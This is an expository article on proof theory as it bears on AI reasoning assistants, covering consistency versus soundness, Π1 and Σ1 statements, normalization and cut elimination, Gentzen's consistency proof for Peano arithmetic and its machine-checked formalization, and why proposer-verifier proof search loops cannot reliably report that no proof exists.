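# Consistency and soundness guarantees for AI reasoning assistants, and their limits

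## What consistency and soundness say about a reasoning system

AI reasoning assistants are programs, most of them built on large language models, that work towards an answer through a series of written steps. Some write the steps in a formal language, which is exact enough for a small program to check each one. Others write in an ordinary language such as English, where no such check exists. Since the 1920s, logicians have asked whether the rules of formal languages could ever lead to a contradiction, and for many systems they have proved that the rules cannot. Such a proof covers every chain of steps the rules allow, regardless of who or what wrote them or how they were found.

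A reasoning system is consistent if it never yields a contradiction, and sound if it yields only truths. People often treat the two properties as the same, which causes problems for some statements but not for others.

### A system small enough to inspect

A formal system is a precisely defined language together with axioms, which are the statements to start from, and rules for getting new statements from old ones. There may be infinitely many axioms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* requires that a mechanical procedure be able to tell whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. This condition ensures that a program can always decide whether something is a derivation, which is a finite object built from axioms and assumptions by the rules.

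A very small reasoning system has the statements E0, E1, E2 and so on, along with their negations, "not E0", "not E1" and so on. Its only axiom is E0, and its only rule is to infer E(n+2) from En. The sequence E0, E2, E4 is a derivation of E4. The intended reading of En is "n is even", but the rules don't depend on that reading.

A system is consistent if it never derives, without assumptions, both a statement and its negation. The small system is consistent because its axiom contains no "not" and its rule never introduces one, so no derivation ends in a negation. Checking the axiom and the rule is enough to establish this for all of the system's infinitely many derivations.

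A system is sound if everything it can derive is true under its intended interpretation. The small system is also sound, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number.

A system is complete if, for every statement, it derives either the statement or its negation. The small system fails this, because it derives neither E1 nor "not E1". Adding the axiom "not E1" and a rule from "not En" to "not E(n+2)" repairs the gap. (Logicians also use "complete" for a set of logical rules that derives everything the assumptions imply, which is a different property.)

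If we instead add E1 to the original system as an axiom, the system derives En for every whole number n. It is still consistent, because it cannot derive a statement containing "not". But it is unsound, because it derives E3 and 3 is not even. If En meant "n is a whole number", the same system would be sound. A consistent system can therefore derive many false statements, because consistency depends only on the symbols and rules, while soundness also depends on what the symbols mean.

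Incompleteness is the least alarming of the three defects for an assistant, since it leaves some questions unanswered but does not make any answer wrong. It is also unavoidable, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that every consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic has some statement that it can neither prove nor refute.

### One contradiction is enough

Suppose someone adds both E1 and "not E1" to the small system. The system now derives that the number 1 both has and lacks the property E, but "not E1" is the only negation it derives, so it still can't derive "not E4". But if the system also has the ordinary rules for "or", it can derive every statement from the contradiction. Let Q be any statement.

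1. E1 holds, so "E1 or Q" holds.
2. But "not E1" holds too.
3. So Q, the only alternative left, must hold.

Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Paulson (2024), in *Contradictions and the Principle of Explosion*, traces the argument to William of Soissons, a logician in twelfth-century Paris, but notes that it is circular as a justification of explosion in natural deduction. In that style of formal system, each connective has its own rules for introducing and using it, and step 3 relies on a rule that anything follows from falsity. Paulson instead looks to particular theories for support. In arithmetic, 1 = 0 makes any two numbers m and n equal without any special rule, because multiplying both sides by m gives m = 0 and multiplying by n gives n = 0.

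Some logics avoid explosion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* defines paraconsistent logics as the ones that do. Lean, a widely used proof assistant (software that checks formal statements and proofs written by people or programs), is not paraconsistent. Its rule `False.elim` derives any statement from Lean's built-in falsity, `False`. Lean's official textbook demonstrates the danger by declaring an axiom that `False` holds and then proving 1 = 0 on the next line.

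For a program that searches for proofs, a contradiction is much worse than a false axiom that is consistent with the others. The false axiom makes the theorems that depend on it unreliable, but a contradiction makes every statement provable along with its negation, so a proof of a statement is no longer evidence that it is true.

### Consistent and still wrong

Serious mathematical theories can behave like the unsound toy system of even numbers. ZFC is the standard list of axioms for set theory, and it suffices for practically all ordinary mathematics. Since whole numbers can encode derivations, arithmetic can express "ZFC is consistent" as the statement that no number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms of ZFC. Logicians write this statement as Con(ZFC). Adding the negation of Con(ZFC) to ZFC as an axiom gives a new theory.

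Assume that ZFC is consistent, and form a new theory by adding the axiom ¬Con(ZFC), which states that ZFC is inconsistent. If the new theory were inconsistent, ZFC alone would refute this axiom and so prove Con(ZFC), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The new theory is therefore consistent, but it proves in one line the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent.

*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) uses this pair of theories to warn about a common kind of reassurance, a proof that two systems are equiconsistent, meaning that one is free of contradiction exactly when the other is. ZFC and ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent" are equiconsistent, but they do not prove the same things. Bresolin and Mamino write that a proof in the second theory "would hardly be persuasive".

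Such a theory does not contradict itself by proving that a derivation of 0 = 1 exists. For any particular number, a finite computation determines whether it encodes such a derivation, and the theory correctly proves that 0 does not, that 1 does not, and so on for each number. It also proves that some number does, but it does not prove this of any particular number.

### Which theorems consistency protects

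What consistency guarantees about a theorem depends on the theorem's logical form. Some properties of whole numbers can be checked by a program, meaning that the program answers yes or no for each number after finitely many steps. For such a property, a Σ1 ("sigma-one") statement has the form "some number has the property", and a Π1 ("pi-one") statement has the form "every number has the property". Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that one example is enough to establish a true Σ1 statement, whereas a Π1 statement needs a proof because no finite list of examples can establish it.

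Fermat's last theorem is Π1. It states that for all positive whole numbers x, y, z and n, with n above 2, xⁿ + yⁿ differs from zⁿ, and anyone can check each case by arithmetic. The four "for all"s count as one because a single number can encode all four values. "This program eventually stops" is Σ1 because it means there is some number of steps after which the program has stopped.

A consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 statement. Robinson arithmetic, a set of seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, is enough. Suppose a theory T contains Robinson arithmetic and proves that every number has property P, when in fact some number lacks it.

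1. Some particular number, say 6,174, lacks P.
2. A finite computation shows this, and T can reproduce any such computation as a derivation. So T proves that 6,174 lacks P.
3. T also proves that every number has P, and therefore that 6,174 has it.

T is then inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the theorem is true, and the argument doesn't assume that the axioms of T describe anything real. Kang and Kim apply this argument to software. The claim that a program never does some forbidden thing, whatever its input and however long it runs, is Π1, so if a consistent theory proves the claim, it is true of the program as the theory models it.

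The same reasoning fails for Σ1 statements. Suppose T proves that some number has P when none does. For each number, T also proves that it lacks P, but these are infinitely many separate derivations. T need not have a single finite derivation that covers them all, and without one there need not be a contradiction. One example is ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent". Consider a program that lists derivations from ZFC and stops if it reaches a derivation of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but the theory proves that it stops. Logicians call a theory 1-consistent if it proves no false Σ1 statements, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Even without 1-consistency, a user has some protection in practice, because they can ask for the number and check it, and no number will pass if the theorem is false.

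Logicians wanted consistency proofs largely because consistency protects Π1 statements. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to justify the use of infinite sets to people who trusted only finite, concrete reasoning about numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018) states the relevant theorem: if an elementary theory F proves that a stronger theory T is consistent, and T proves a Π1 statement, then F proves that statement too. In a 1927 lecture, Hilbert used Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Given an elementary consistency proof, a proof of Fermat's theorem that used infinite sets could be turned into one that did not.

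Many interesting mathematical statements are neither Π1 nor Σ1. The twin prime conjecture is that beyond every number there is some pair of primes differing by 2. Because this has an "every" followed by a "some", the argument from consistency alone doesn't apply. Bresolin and Mamino imagine a mathematician who receives a Lean proof of the conjecture and accepts that Lean's logic is consistent. They conclude that the mathematician should believe the conjecture, but they need a further theorem to justify this. They prove that Lean's logic and ZFC plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist) yield exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts those set-theoretic axioms as true can therefore accept the conjecture, but accepting only that they are consistent is not enough for this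 argument.

### Proofs as programs

Lean and the older proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) check proofs using a correspondence between logic and programming, which Philip Wadler surveys in *Propositions as Types* (2015). A type is a kind of data, such as "number" or "list of numbers". The correspondence treats a statement as a type and its proofs as the data of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that holds a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The textbook for Lean begins with the statement p → q → p, "if p, then if q, then p". Its proof is the function `fun hp => fun hq => hp`, which takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns the proof of p. To check it, Lean works out the function's type and compares it with the statement. `False` is a type meant to have no data, so Lean's logic is consistent if and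 only if nobody can write an expression of type `False` without adding an axiom that permits it.

### Two kinds of assistant

Kang and Kim describe a loop between a statistical proposer and a deductive verifier, in which a language model proposes formal proofs and a checker accepts or rejects each one. Whether the model guessed, copied or reasoned well does not affect whether an accepted proof is a derivation. A better model finds proofs sooner and finds more of them within a given budget, but its failure to find a proof still does not reliably show that none exists. Kang and Kim prove that in a consistent theory with basic arithmetic, any such loop with a computable rule for giving up will give up on infinitely many statements that do have proofs.

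In the other arrangement, the model reasons in ordinary language and no program checks its steps. According to Scientific American, the experimental OpenAI model that reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems wrote its proofs over hours without external aids. People have to judge such proofs, which becomes laborious at research level. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten specialised research problems and states that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

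The same model can work both informally and in a formal proof system. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, an internal model found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

A guarantee about the formal arrangement requires the logic to be consistent, or sound where the theorem is of a kind that consistency does not protect. It also requires the program that implements the logic to accept only genuine derivations. Kang and Kim stress that neither of these implies the other, since a faultless checker can implement a logic that proves falsehoods, and a faulty checker can accept a non-derivation in a good logic. The question must also be translated correctly. Someone who wants to know whether 3 is even and enters E3 into the small system with the extra axiom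 gets a correct derivation in a consistent system. If E means "is a whole number" in that system, the derived statement is true but does not answer the question. Likewise, a Lean file for one of the ten results supports the formal statement it contains, but somebody has to read both that statement and the one in the manuscript to judge whether they match.

If the rules are consistent, the checker is correct and the question has been translated accurately, the reasoning that led the model to its proof needs no guarantee of its own. For an assistant that works in ordinary language, that reasoning is nearly all there is to guarantee, because it has no checker and no fixed list of rules that anyone could prove consistent. The problem of translation mostly disappears, since the question can stay in the user's own words, but a guarantee would have to cover every inference the model might write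 in ordinary language.

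## How normal forms prove that no contradiction can be derived

The toy system of even numbers was easy to prove consistent because none of its rules can produce a "not". Ordinary logic is harder because one of its rules takes "A implies B" together with A and yields B, which can be any statement, including falsity. Checking the rules one at a time therefore doesn't rule out a long derivation that ends in a contradiction. In the 1930s the German logician Gerhard Gentzen showed how to rewrite any derivation in pure logic into a more direct one with the same conclusion. A direct derivation without assumptions cannot end in falsity, and examining its last step is almost enough to prove this.

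### Introduction and elimination rules

Gentzen wanted a system close to how mathematicians argue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory*, he observed that in real proofs mathematicians start from assumptions rather than logical axioms, take the assumptions apart, and build the conclusion from the pieces. His system of natural deduction therefore gives each connective introduction rules for deriving a statement with that connective and elimination rules for using one. In the table below, ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The last column gives the matching program.

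| Rule | From | Infer | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∧ introduction | A, B | A ∧ B | ⟨a, b⟩, a pair |
| ∧ elimination | A ∧ B | A (or B) | fst p (or snd p), one half of the pair p |
| → introduction | a derivation of B from the temporary assumption A | A → B | λx. b, a function |
| → elimination | A → B, A | B | f a, the function f applied to a |

The notation λx. b means the same as Lean's `fun x => b`, and logicians call such expressions lambda terms. Here x stands for an unknown proof of A. Once the rule produces A → B, the derivation no longer depends on A, and logicians say that the rule discharges the assumption.

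Falsity (⊥) has an elimination rule, the principle of explosion, but no introduction rule. "Not A" is short for A → ⊥, so anyone who has derived both A and "not A" can derive ⊥ with one → elimination.

### A detour and its removal

A detour is an introduction followed at once by an elimination of the same connective. For example, a proof might derive the larger statement A ∧ B from A and B, then immediately derive A from it, returning to a statement it already had. Gentzen also called these places "hillocks".

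The next derivation takes an unnecessary detour to prove B from the assumptions A and B. It first proves the lemma that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A, then applies the lemma and extracts B from the result.

| Line | Statement | Reason | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ∧ B | temporary assumption | x |
| 2 | B | ∧ elimination, 1 | snd x |
| 3 | A | ∧ elimination, 1 | fst x |
| 4 | B ∧ A | ∧ introduction, 2 and 3 | ⟨snd x, fst x⟩ |
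| 5 | (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A) | → introduction, discharging 1 | λx. ⟨snd x, fst x⟩ |
| 6 | A | assumption | a |
| 7 | B | assumption | b |
| 8 | A ∧ B | ∧ introduction, 6 and 7 | ⟨a, b⟩ |
| 9 | B ∧ A | → elimination, 5 and 8 | (λx. ⟨snd x, fst x⟩) ⟨a, b⟩ |
| 10 | B | ∧ elimination, 9 | fst ((λx. ⟨snd x, fst x⟩) ⟨a, b⟩) |

Line 5 introduces an implication and line 9 eliminates it. We remove this detour by replacing each use of the temporary assumption in the derivation of line 4 with the derivation of A ∧ B from line 8. In the program, this replaces x with ⟨a, b⟩, as a computer does when it calls a function. Three more steps bring the proof to normal form.

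| Statements in the derivation | Program | Size of largest detour | Detours of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ten lines above | fst ((λx. ⟨snd x, fst x⟩) ⟨a, b⟩) | 7 | 1 |
| A, B, A ∧ B, B, A, B ∧ A, B | fst ⟨snd ⟨a, b⟩, fst ⟨a, b⟩⟩ | 3 | 3 |
| A, B, A ∧ B, B, B ∧ A, B | fst ⟨snd ⟨a, b⟩, a⟩ | 3 | 2 |
| A, B, B ∧ A, B | fst ⟨b, a⟩ | 3 | 1 |
| B | b | none | 0 |

In the third row, the derivation uses the assumption A directly instead of deriving it from A ∧ B. In the fourth row, it does the same for B. In the last row, it no longer builds B ∧ A only to extract B, so just the assumption B remains. This is the normal form, and b is the value that the program computes, since normalizing a proof and running the program are the same process.

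The first step removed one detour and created three, so the number of detours does not measure progress. Length does not either, because a derivation that uses its temporary assumption fifty times receives fifty copies of whatever replaces it. *New Proofs of Weak Normalization for Propositional Logic* (Suresh, 2026) describes the measure in the last two columns. The size of a detour is the number of letters and connectives in the statement that it introduces and eliminates, so A ∧ B has size 3. Each step removes a largest detour that has no others of the same size inside it. Removing a detour on an implication can create new ones only on the two halves of the implication, which are smaller, and it copies only smaller detours. The number in the last column therefore falls by one, and when it reaches zero, the number in the column before it falls, so the process must stop.

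Adding "or" to the language makes the bookkeeping much harder. The elimination rule for "or" derives the same conclusion in each of two cases. A step below the case split may undo an introduction many lines earlier, inside one of the cases, so the two halves of the detour are not adjacent. To remove the detour, the later step must first be moved into both cases, which duplicates part of the derivation. Suresh found local rules for choosing the next reduction and formalized the whole proof in about 5,000 lines of Lean, including an algorithm that always stops. The proof covers propositional logic both with and without the classical principle "A or not A".

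### Removing lemmas

Gentzen could not prove normalization for classical natural deduction, so he invented a second formalism, the sequent calculus. Its lines, called sequents, have the form Γ ⊢ C, where Γ lists the assumptions and C is the conclusion. Its rules introduce connectives on either side of the ⊢ sign. A derivation starts from sequents such as A ⊢ A, and one special rule, the cut rule, allows the use of a lemma A:

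From Γ ⊢ A and Δ, A ⊢ C, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ C.

Gentzen's main theorem, published in his thesis of 1934–35, is that every derivation with cuts can be turned into one without them. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, gives a compact proof for the version of logic without "A or not A". Take a cut whose lemma is P → Q, with P and Q too simple to contain any connectives, and suppose both sides have just introduced the implication. The left side derived Γ ⊢ P → Q from Γ, P ⊢ Q. The right side derived Δ, P → Q ⊢ C from the two sequents Δ ⊢ P and Δ, Q ⊢ C. The cut then gave Γ, Δ ⊢ C. The same conclusion follows without the implication:

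1. Cut Δ ⊢ P against Γ, P ⊢ Q. The lemma is now P, and the result is Γ, Δ ⊢ Q.
2. Cut this against Δ, Q ⊢ C. The lemma is now Q, and the result is Γ, Δ ⊢ C.

The two cuts that replaced the original are each smaller by Aryal's measure, even though the derivation may have grown taller. The first part of the measure is the rank of the lemma, meaning how deeply its connectives nest, and it has fallen from 1 to 0. The second part, which matters only when the rank stays the same, is the combined height of the two derivations above the cut. If one of these derivations did not introduce the lemma in its last step, the cut moves up past that step, and the combined height falls. Cuts on P and Q can only move up in this way, since no rule introduces a statement without connectives. Eventually they reach a starting sequent such as P ⊢ P, where the cut contributes nothing and can be removed.

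Gentzen proved normalization for natural deduction without "A or not A" in a handwritten draft of his thesis, but left the proof out of the printed version. Dag Prawitz published a normalization theorem in 1965, and Gentzen's draft was found in 2005 among the papers of his teacher Paul Bernays.

### From normal forms to consistency

The lemma in the ten-line derivation, (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A), is not a subformula of either assumption or of the conclusion. A normal derivation contains only subformulas of its assumptions and conclusion. This subformula property follows from the form of the rules.

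Take an elimination step in a normal derivation and look at the statement that it takes apart. That statement cannot come from an introduction, because the two steps together would be a detour. It is therefore an assumption, or else it comes from another elimination, and the same question arises one step higher. The chain must end at an assumption, and each elimination along it yields a part of the statement above. Introductions run the other way, since what they start from, including any assumption they discharge, is part of what they produce. So every statement in a normal derivation is part of the conclusion or of an assumption that the derivation has not discharged. In the sequent calculus this is easier to see. Cut is the only rule that makes a statement disappear, so in a cut-free derivation everything higher up survives as a part of something in the last line. (When the language has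 "for all" and "some", the parts include instances, such as "3 is even" for "every number is even".)

Suppose a normal derivation ends in ⊥ and has no undischarged assumptions. ⊥ has no introduction rule, so the last step must be an elimination. Following the chain of eliminations upwards leads to an assumption. Only an → introduction between that assumption and the last line could have discharged it, but the chain contains only eliminations. The assumption is therefore undischarged, which contradicts what we supposed, so no such derivation exists. A derivation of ⊥ with detours cannot exist either, since removing the detours would produce a normal one.

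The argument has four premises:

1. **A fixed language.** Every statement consists of known connectives and symbols, so its form and its parts are never in doubt.
2. **A closed list of rules.** A derivation uses the listed rules and nothing else.
3. **Every derivation normalizes.** It has a normal form with the same conclusion and no extra assumptions.
4. **No normal derivation ends in falsity,** unless it has undischarged assumptions.

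Premises 1 and 2 make it possible to prove the other two by checking each connective and rule. A single addition to the list can invalidate that proof. For example, if someone adds falsity itself as an axiom, the derivation consisting of that axiom alone is already normal, so premise 4 fails. None of the premises concerns how a derivation was found.

### Why termination is the hard part

Premise 3 is harder to prove than premise 4. It requires that a process which copies material and creates new detours always ends, and in some systems it does not. Counting the largest detours proves that the process ends for "and" and "implies", but only because new detours are smaller than the one removed. In stronger systems, a general statement can be applied to a statement larger than itself, so new detours can be larger than the one removed.

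Logicians most often use reducibility, a method that William Tait introduced and Jean-Yves Girard generalized. It is easiest to follow in terms of programs, where the goal is to prove that every computation stops. A proof that simply works up from small programs to large ones fails when one program is applied to another. Knowing that f and a each stop does not settle whether f a stops, because applying f to a can start new computation.

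Tait's answer was to prove something stronger. The Lean proof in *A Modular Lean 4 Framework for Confluence and Strong Normalization* (2025) follows this outline:

- A program of a basic type is reducible if its computation stops, whatever order the steps come in.
- A program of type A → B is reducible if applying it to any reducible program of type A gives a reducible program of type B.

By definition, applying a reducible function to a reducible argument now gives a reducible result. The proof must still show that reducible programs stop, that they stay reducible as they compute, and that a variable or an application is reducible if everything it can turn into in one step is reducible. The fundamental lemma follows from these facts. It states that every well-typed program becomes reducible when its variables are replaced by reducible programs. Variables are themselves reducible, so the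 lemma applies when each variable is replaced by itself. This leaves the program unchanged, so every well-typed program is reducible and therefore stops. *A formalization of System I with type Top in Agda* (2026) gives an independent proof for a related system in another proof assistant, and that proof ends the same way.

This proves more than premise 3 requires, because it shows that reductions terminate in any order. This property is called strong normalization, and Prawitz proved it for natural deduction in 1971 using Tait's and Girard's work. Girard extended the method to System F, where a program can take any type as input, even its own. Defining reducibility from smaller types up would be circular there, so Girard let a type variable stand for any set of programs that satisfies the three facts above. But the proof then ranges over arbitrary sets of programs, so a sceptic has to assume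 more to accept the theorem.

### Arithmetic and the ordinal ε0

Peano arithmetic adds to pure logic axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, along with the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Gentzen meant to treat induction as one more rule and prove consistency as before. By early 1933 he had realised that this would not work. The proof of a simple statement may need induction on an arbitrarily more complicated one, so the subformula property fails.

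However, he did not need it for every theorem, because it was enough to show that nobody can derive 0 = 1. As *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026) explains, proofs in Gentzen's tradition take a derivation of a statement simple enough to check by calculation and remove the inductions and the quantifiers ("for all" and "some"). What remains is little more than calculation, which does not yield 0 = 1. The hard part was again to show that the removal process ends, and Gentzen needed a supply of measures larger than the whole numbers to do so.

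Ordinals extend counting past the whole numbers. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The ordinal ε0 ("epsilon-nought") is the first one beyond every such tower of ω's. A descending sequence of ordinals always ends. For example, a countdown from ω must begin by dropping to some whole number, which can be as large as you like, but only finitely many steps remain after that.

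Each ordinal below ε0 also has a finite name. Bryce and Goré (2026), in *A Formally Verified Constructive Proof of the Consistency of Peano Arithmetic*, write these ordinals as nested lists. The empty list `[]` is 0, and a list `[α, β, …]` is ω^α + ω^β + …. For example, `[[]]` is ω⁰, or 1, `[[[]]]` is ω, and `[[[]], [[]]]` is ω·2. A short program can determine which of two such lists represents the larger ordinal.

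Gentzen assigned each derivation an ordinal below ε0 and showed that his reductions lower it. The reductions must therefore end if every descending sequence of ordinals below ε0 ends, an assumption logicians call induction up to ε0. He had his first proof ready in December 1934. Bernays and Kurt Gödel went over a second version while crossing the Atlantic in September 1935 and objected to it. Gentzen first stated the induction up to ε0 explicitly in the version he published in 1936.

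How much this reassures someone who doubts Peano arithmetic depends on which of two assumptions they find more evident. Peano arithmetic uses induction only along the whole numbers, but for properties of any complexity, while Gentzen's proof uses a much longer induction, up to ε0, but only for properties that a calculation can check. Neither assumption implies the other. Gentzen showed in 1943 that Peano arithmetic can prove that it is consistent if induction up to ε0 holds, but cannot prove that this induction holds. Bryce and Goré note that logicians still disagree about whether the proof meets Hilbert's demand for finite methods, since Hilbert never defined them exactly.

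Later logicians used larger ordinals to extend the technique well beyond arithmetic. They have not extended it to the full theory of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no constructive consistency proof of that theory is in sight.

### A machine-checked version

For most of its history, only people had checked this proof. In February 2026, Tlön Uqbar asked Lean's online community, in *Proof theory and Gentzen's consistency proof in assistants*, whether anyone had formalized it. Bryce and Goré had finished a version in Coq (now Rocq) in 2023 as Bryce's honours project, and interest in the question prompted them to release their draft.

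Their proof uses a sequent calculus called PAω, which replaces induction with a rule that infers that every number has property A from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. (They credit this calculus to Gentzen, but infinitary calculi of this kind came later, with Kurt Schütte's work of 1951.) Every derivation has a degree and a height. The degree is a whole number, which is 0 if there are no cuts and otherwise exceeds the number of connectives in the largest lemma. The height is an ordinal below ε0. The central result is that a derivation of degree d + 1 and height α can be rewritten with degree d and height 2^α. For instance, a derivation of degree 3 and height ω + 2 can be rewritten three times to reach degree 0, which removes all the cuts, while its height grows to ω·4, then ω⁴, then ω^(ω³). The height stays below ε0 however many times this step is repeated.

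0 = 1 cannot be derived without cuts, because the calculus starts from true equations and the negations of false ones, and no rule except cut can turn these into 0 = 1 or into copies of 0 = 1 joined by "or". PAω proves everything that Peano arithmetic proves, so Peano arithmetic is consistent too.

Writing this out for a machine exposed several gaps in the usual presentations.

- **Missing heights.** Two standard textbooks translate the axioms of Peano arithmetic into PAω without calculating the heights of the resulting derivations. Without those figures, a reader cannot be sure that the heights stay below ε0. Bryce and Goré worked them out. "A or not A" costs at most 2n + 1 for a statement with n connectives, and the derivations behind each case of induction all have finite height.
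- **A step that does not reverse.** Cut elimination often works by undoing the step that introduced a connective. This fails for "not every number has A". A derivation may have reached that statement twice, from two different counterexamples, and then merged the copies, so there is no single counterexample to put back. The repair came from a 1938 lecture by Gödel, who replaced each such step with a smaller cut.
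- **An overshoot.** In Bryce and Goré's calculus, Gödel's repair could push the height past 2^α for one form of cut, in an edge case where both sides have the same finite height. They changed the definition so that this form of cut adds two to the height instead of one.

They also fixed errors in the unfinished Coq formalization by Morgan Sinclaire that they built on. It defined ordinal exponentiation incorrectly, and several rules that should have increased the height did not. None of these errors threatened Gentzen's theorem, but they show how much of a famous proof can rest on details that textbooks leave to the reader.

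Gentzen's theorem is interesting because it assumes so little, only a weak theory of calculation plus induction up to ε0. With stronger assumptions, consistency is easier to prove. James E Hanson replied to Tlön Uqbar that Lean can prove Peano arithmetic consistent quite easily, by checking that the whole numbers satisfy its axioms. Coq also assumes far more than Gentzen did. Bryce and Goré argue that their Coq proof should not depend on most of that strength, and they wrote it constructively with that in mind. Coq verified that their cut-elimination procedure works and ends as described, but it did not verify that the proof could rest on weaker assumptions.

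### The price of removing lemmas

Each round of Bryce and Goré's procedure replaces the height α with 2^α, and the same growth appears in ordinary finite proofs. The handbook chapter *Introduction to Proof Theory* (Buss, 1998) bounds the size of a cut-free proof by a tower of 2d + 2 twos with the size of the original proof on top, where d is the greatest depth to which connectives and quantifiers nest in any lemma. For a proof of size n with lemmas of depth 1, the bound is 2^(2^(2^(2^n))).

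A cleverer procedure would not help much, because some theorems have short proofs with lemmas, or cuts, but only gigantic ones without them, as Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed in the late 1970s. In *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (1979), Orevkov constructed a series of formulas whose shortest proofs with cuts grow at most linearly. Without cuts, the proofs eventually outgrow any tower of exponentials of fixed height. One formula early in the series has a proof with cuts of at most 253 sequents, but needs at least 10^19200 clauses in resolution, an automated proof search method that doesn't use such lemmas.

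Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, explains where the difference comes from. Suppose that 0 has a property I, that n + 1 has it whenever n does, and that the goal is to prove I for a particular enormous number N. A proof without lemmas has to use the second assumption at least N times. A proof with lemmas can first establish that the property carries over from y to y + 2^x, then use that lemma to prove one about still longer jumps. A few such lemmas are enough to prove I for a number that is a tower of 2s. Buss refined the construction until the lower bound on the length of lemma-free proofs nearly met the best known upper bound, so tower-sized growth is close to unavoidable when lemmas are removed.

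Nobody has to write these proofs down for the consistency argument to work. If a derivation of falsity existed, so would a normal one, even if it were too long for any computer to store, and premise 4 rules that out. Mathematicians and users of proof assistants can therefore keep using lemmas without losing the guarantee.

Researchers now remove lemmas from real proofs mostly to study the proofs. Aryal compiled a random sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean proofs and compared them with mathlib, Lean's main library, which is mostly written by people. Of the OpenAI proofs, 40% were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. In Orevkov's examples, by contrast, intermediate claims make the proofs much shorter.

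## What else normal forms show cannot be derived

A consistency proof shows that one statement, falsity, has no derivation. The same method can show this for many other statements. We consider only normal or cut-free derivations, work out what the last steps of one would have to be, and find that no rule allows them. Proof theory can therefore establish limits on automated reasoners, because a program working in a system cannot derive a statement that has no derivation in that system, whatever search method it uses.

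### What a better search changes

Kang and Kim's Proposer Independence proposition includes the theorem that a loop of proposer and checker returns "no" for infinitely many provable statements. The proposer is any computable function that takes a statement and a number k and returns its kth candidate. Another computable function sets the budget, which is the number of candidates the loop may try. The loop returns "yes" as soon as a candidate passes the check, and "no" if the budget runs out.

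The loop's "yes" is always right, because the candidate that passed is a proof, but its "no" is wrong for infinitely many provable statements. If there were only finitely many such exceptions, a program could store them in a table and use it to correct the loop's answers. That program would decide, for every statement, whether it is provable, which no program can do for a consistent theory with basic arithmetic. The argument assumes only that the proposer is computable, so it covers both a program that lists all strings in alphabetical order and a language model whose random choices are fixed in advance.

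A better proposer finds proofs of more theorems but doesn't make any more statements provable, because the axioms and rules alone determine which statements have derivations. Removing the budget doesn't make "no proof found" reliable either. A loop that eventually tries every candidate will find a proof of every theorem, but it runs forever on an unprovable statement, and an observer can never tell from the failures alone whether the statement is unprovable or the loop just hasn't reached its proof yet.

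For some systems, a program can establish that a statement has no proof. One is intuitionistic propositional logic, which has "and", "or", "implies" and falsity but not the principle "A or not A". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Gentzen's subformula property gives a decision method for it, because a statement has finitely many parts. If repeated assumptions count as one, only finitely many different lines can occur in a cut-free derivation, so a program can check every possibility. For stronger systems, a proof of underivability has to rule out every derivation, as the exhaustive search does here.

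### Excluded middle

Cut elimination shows that the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", cannot be derived in intuitionistic logic. Its absence from the rules isn't enough to show this, because a combination of other rules might produce it. *Gentzen-Style Sequent Calculi* (Kuznetsov, 2017) gives rules for intuitionistic logic in which exactly one statement stands to the right of the ⊢ sign. Suppose that ⊢ p ∨ ¬p has a derivation, where p is a statement without connectives, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Then it also has a derivation that doesn't use the cut rule.

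1. There are no assumptions on the left, so the last step cannot be a rule that acts on assumptions. It must be the rule that introduces "or", which infers A ∨ B from A or from B. The line above is therefore ⊢ p or ⊢ ¬p.
2. It is not ⊢ p, because no rule introduces a statement without connectives, and every starting sequent has something on the left.
3. If it is ⊢ ¬p, which is short for ⊢ p → ⊥, the line above that is p ⊢ ⊥. Every line higher up then has ⊥ on the right and nothing but copies of p on the left. Starting sequents have the form A ⊢ A or ⊥ ⊢ A, so the derivation has nowhere to start.

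The first step works for any "or" statement. If intuitionistic logic proves A ∨ B without assumptions, it proves A or it proves B. Kuznetsov shows in the same way that a proof of "some x has the property" must contain a proof for a particular term. His example of a statement that fails this test is the drinker's formula: in any bar there is somebody such that, if that person drinks, everybody drinks. This is true classically, because if everybody drinks, any person will do, and otherwise a person who does not drink makes the "if" clause false. An intuitionistic derivation would have to contain a proof for a particular term, and no term works for every bar.

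Classical sequent calculus allows several statements on the right, which count as alternatives, and this is enough to derive excluded middle. From p ⊢ p we get ⊢ p, ¬p. Introducing "or" on each alternative gives two copies of p ∨ ¬p, and a further rule merges them.

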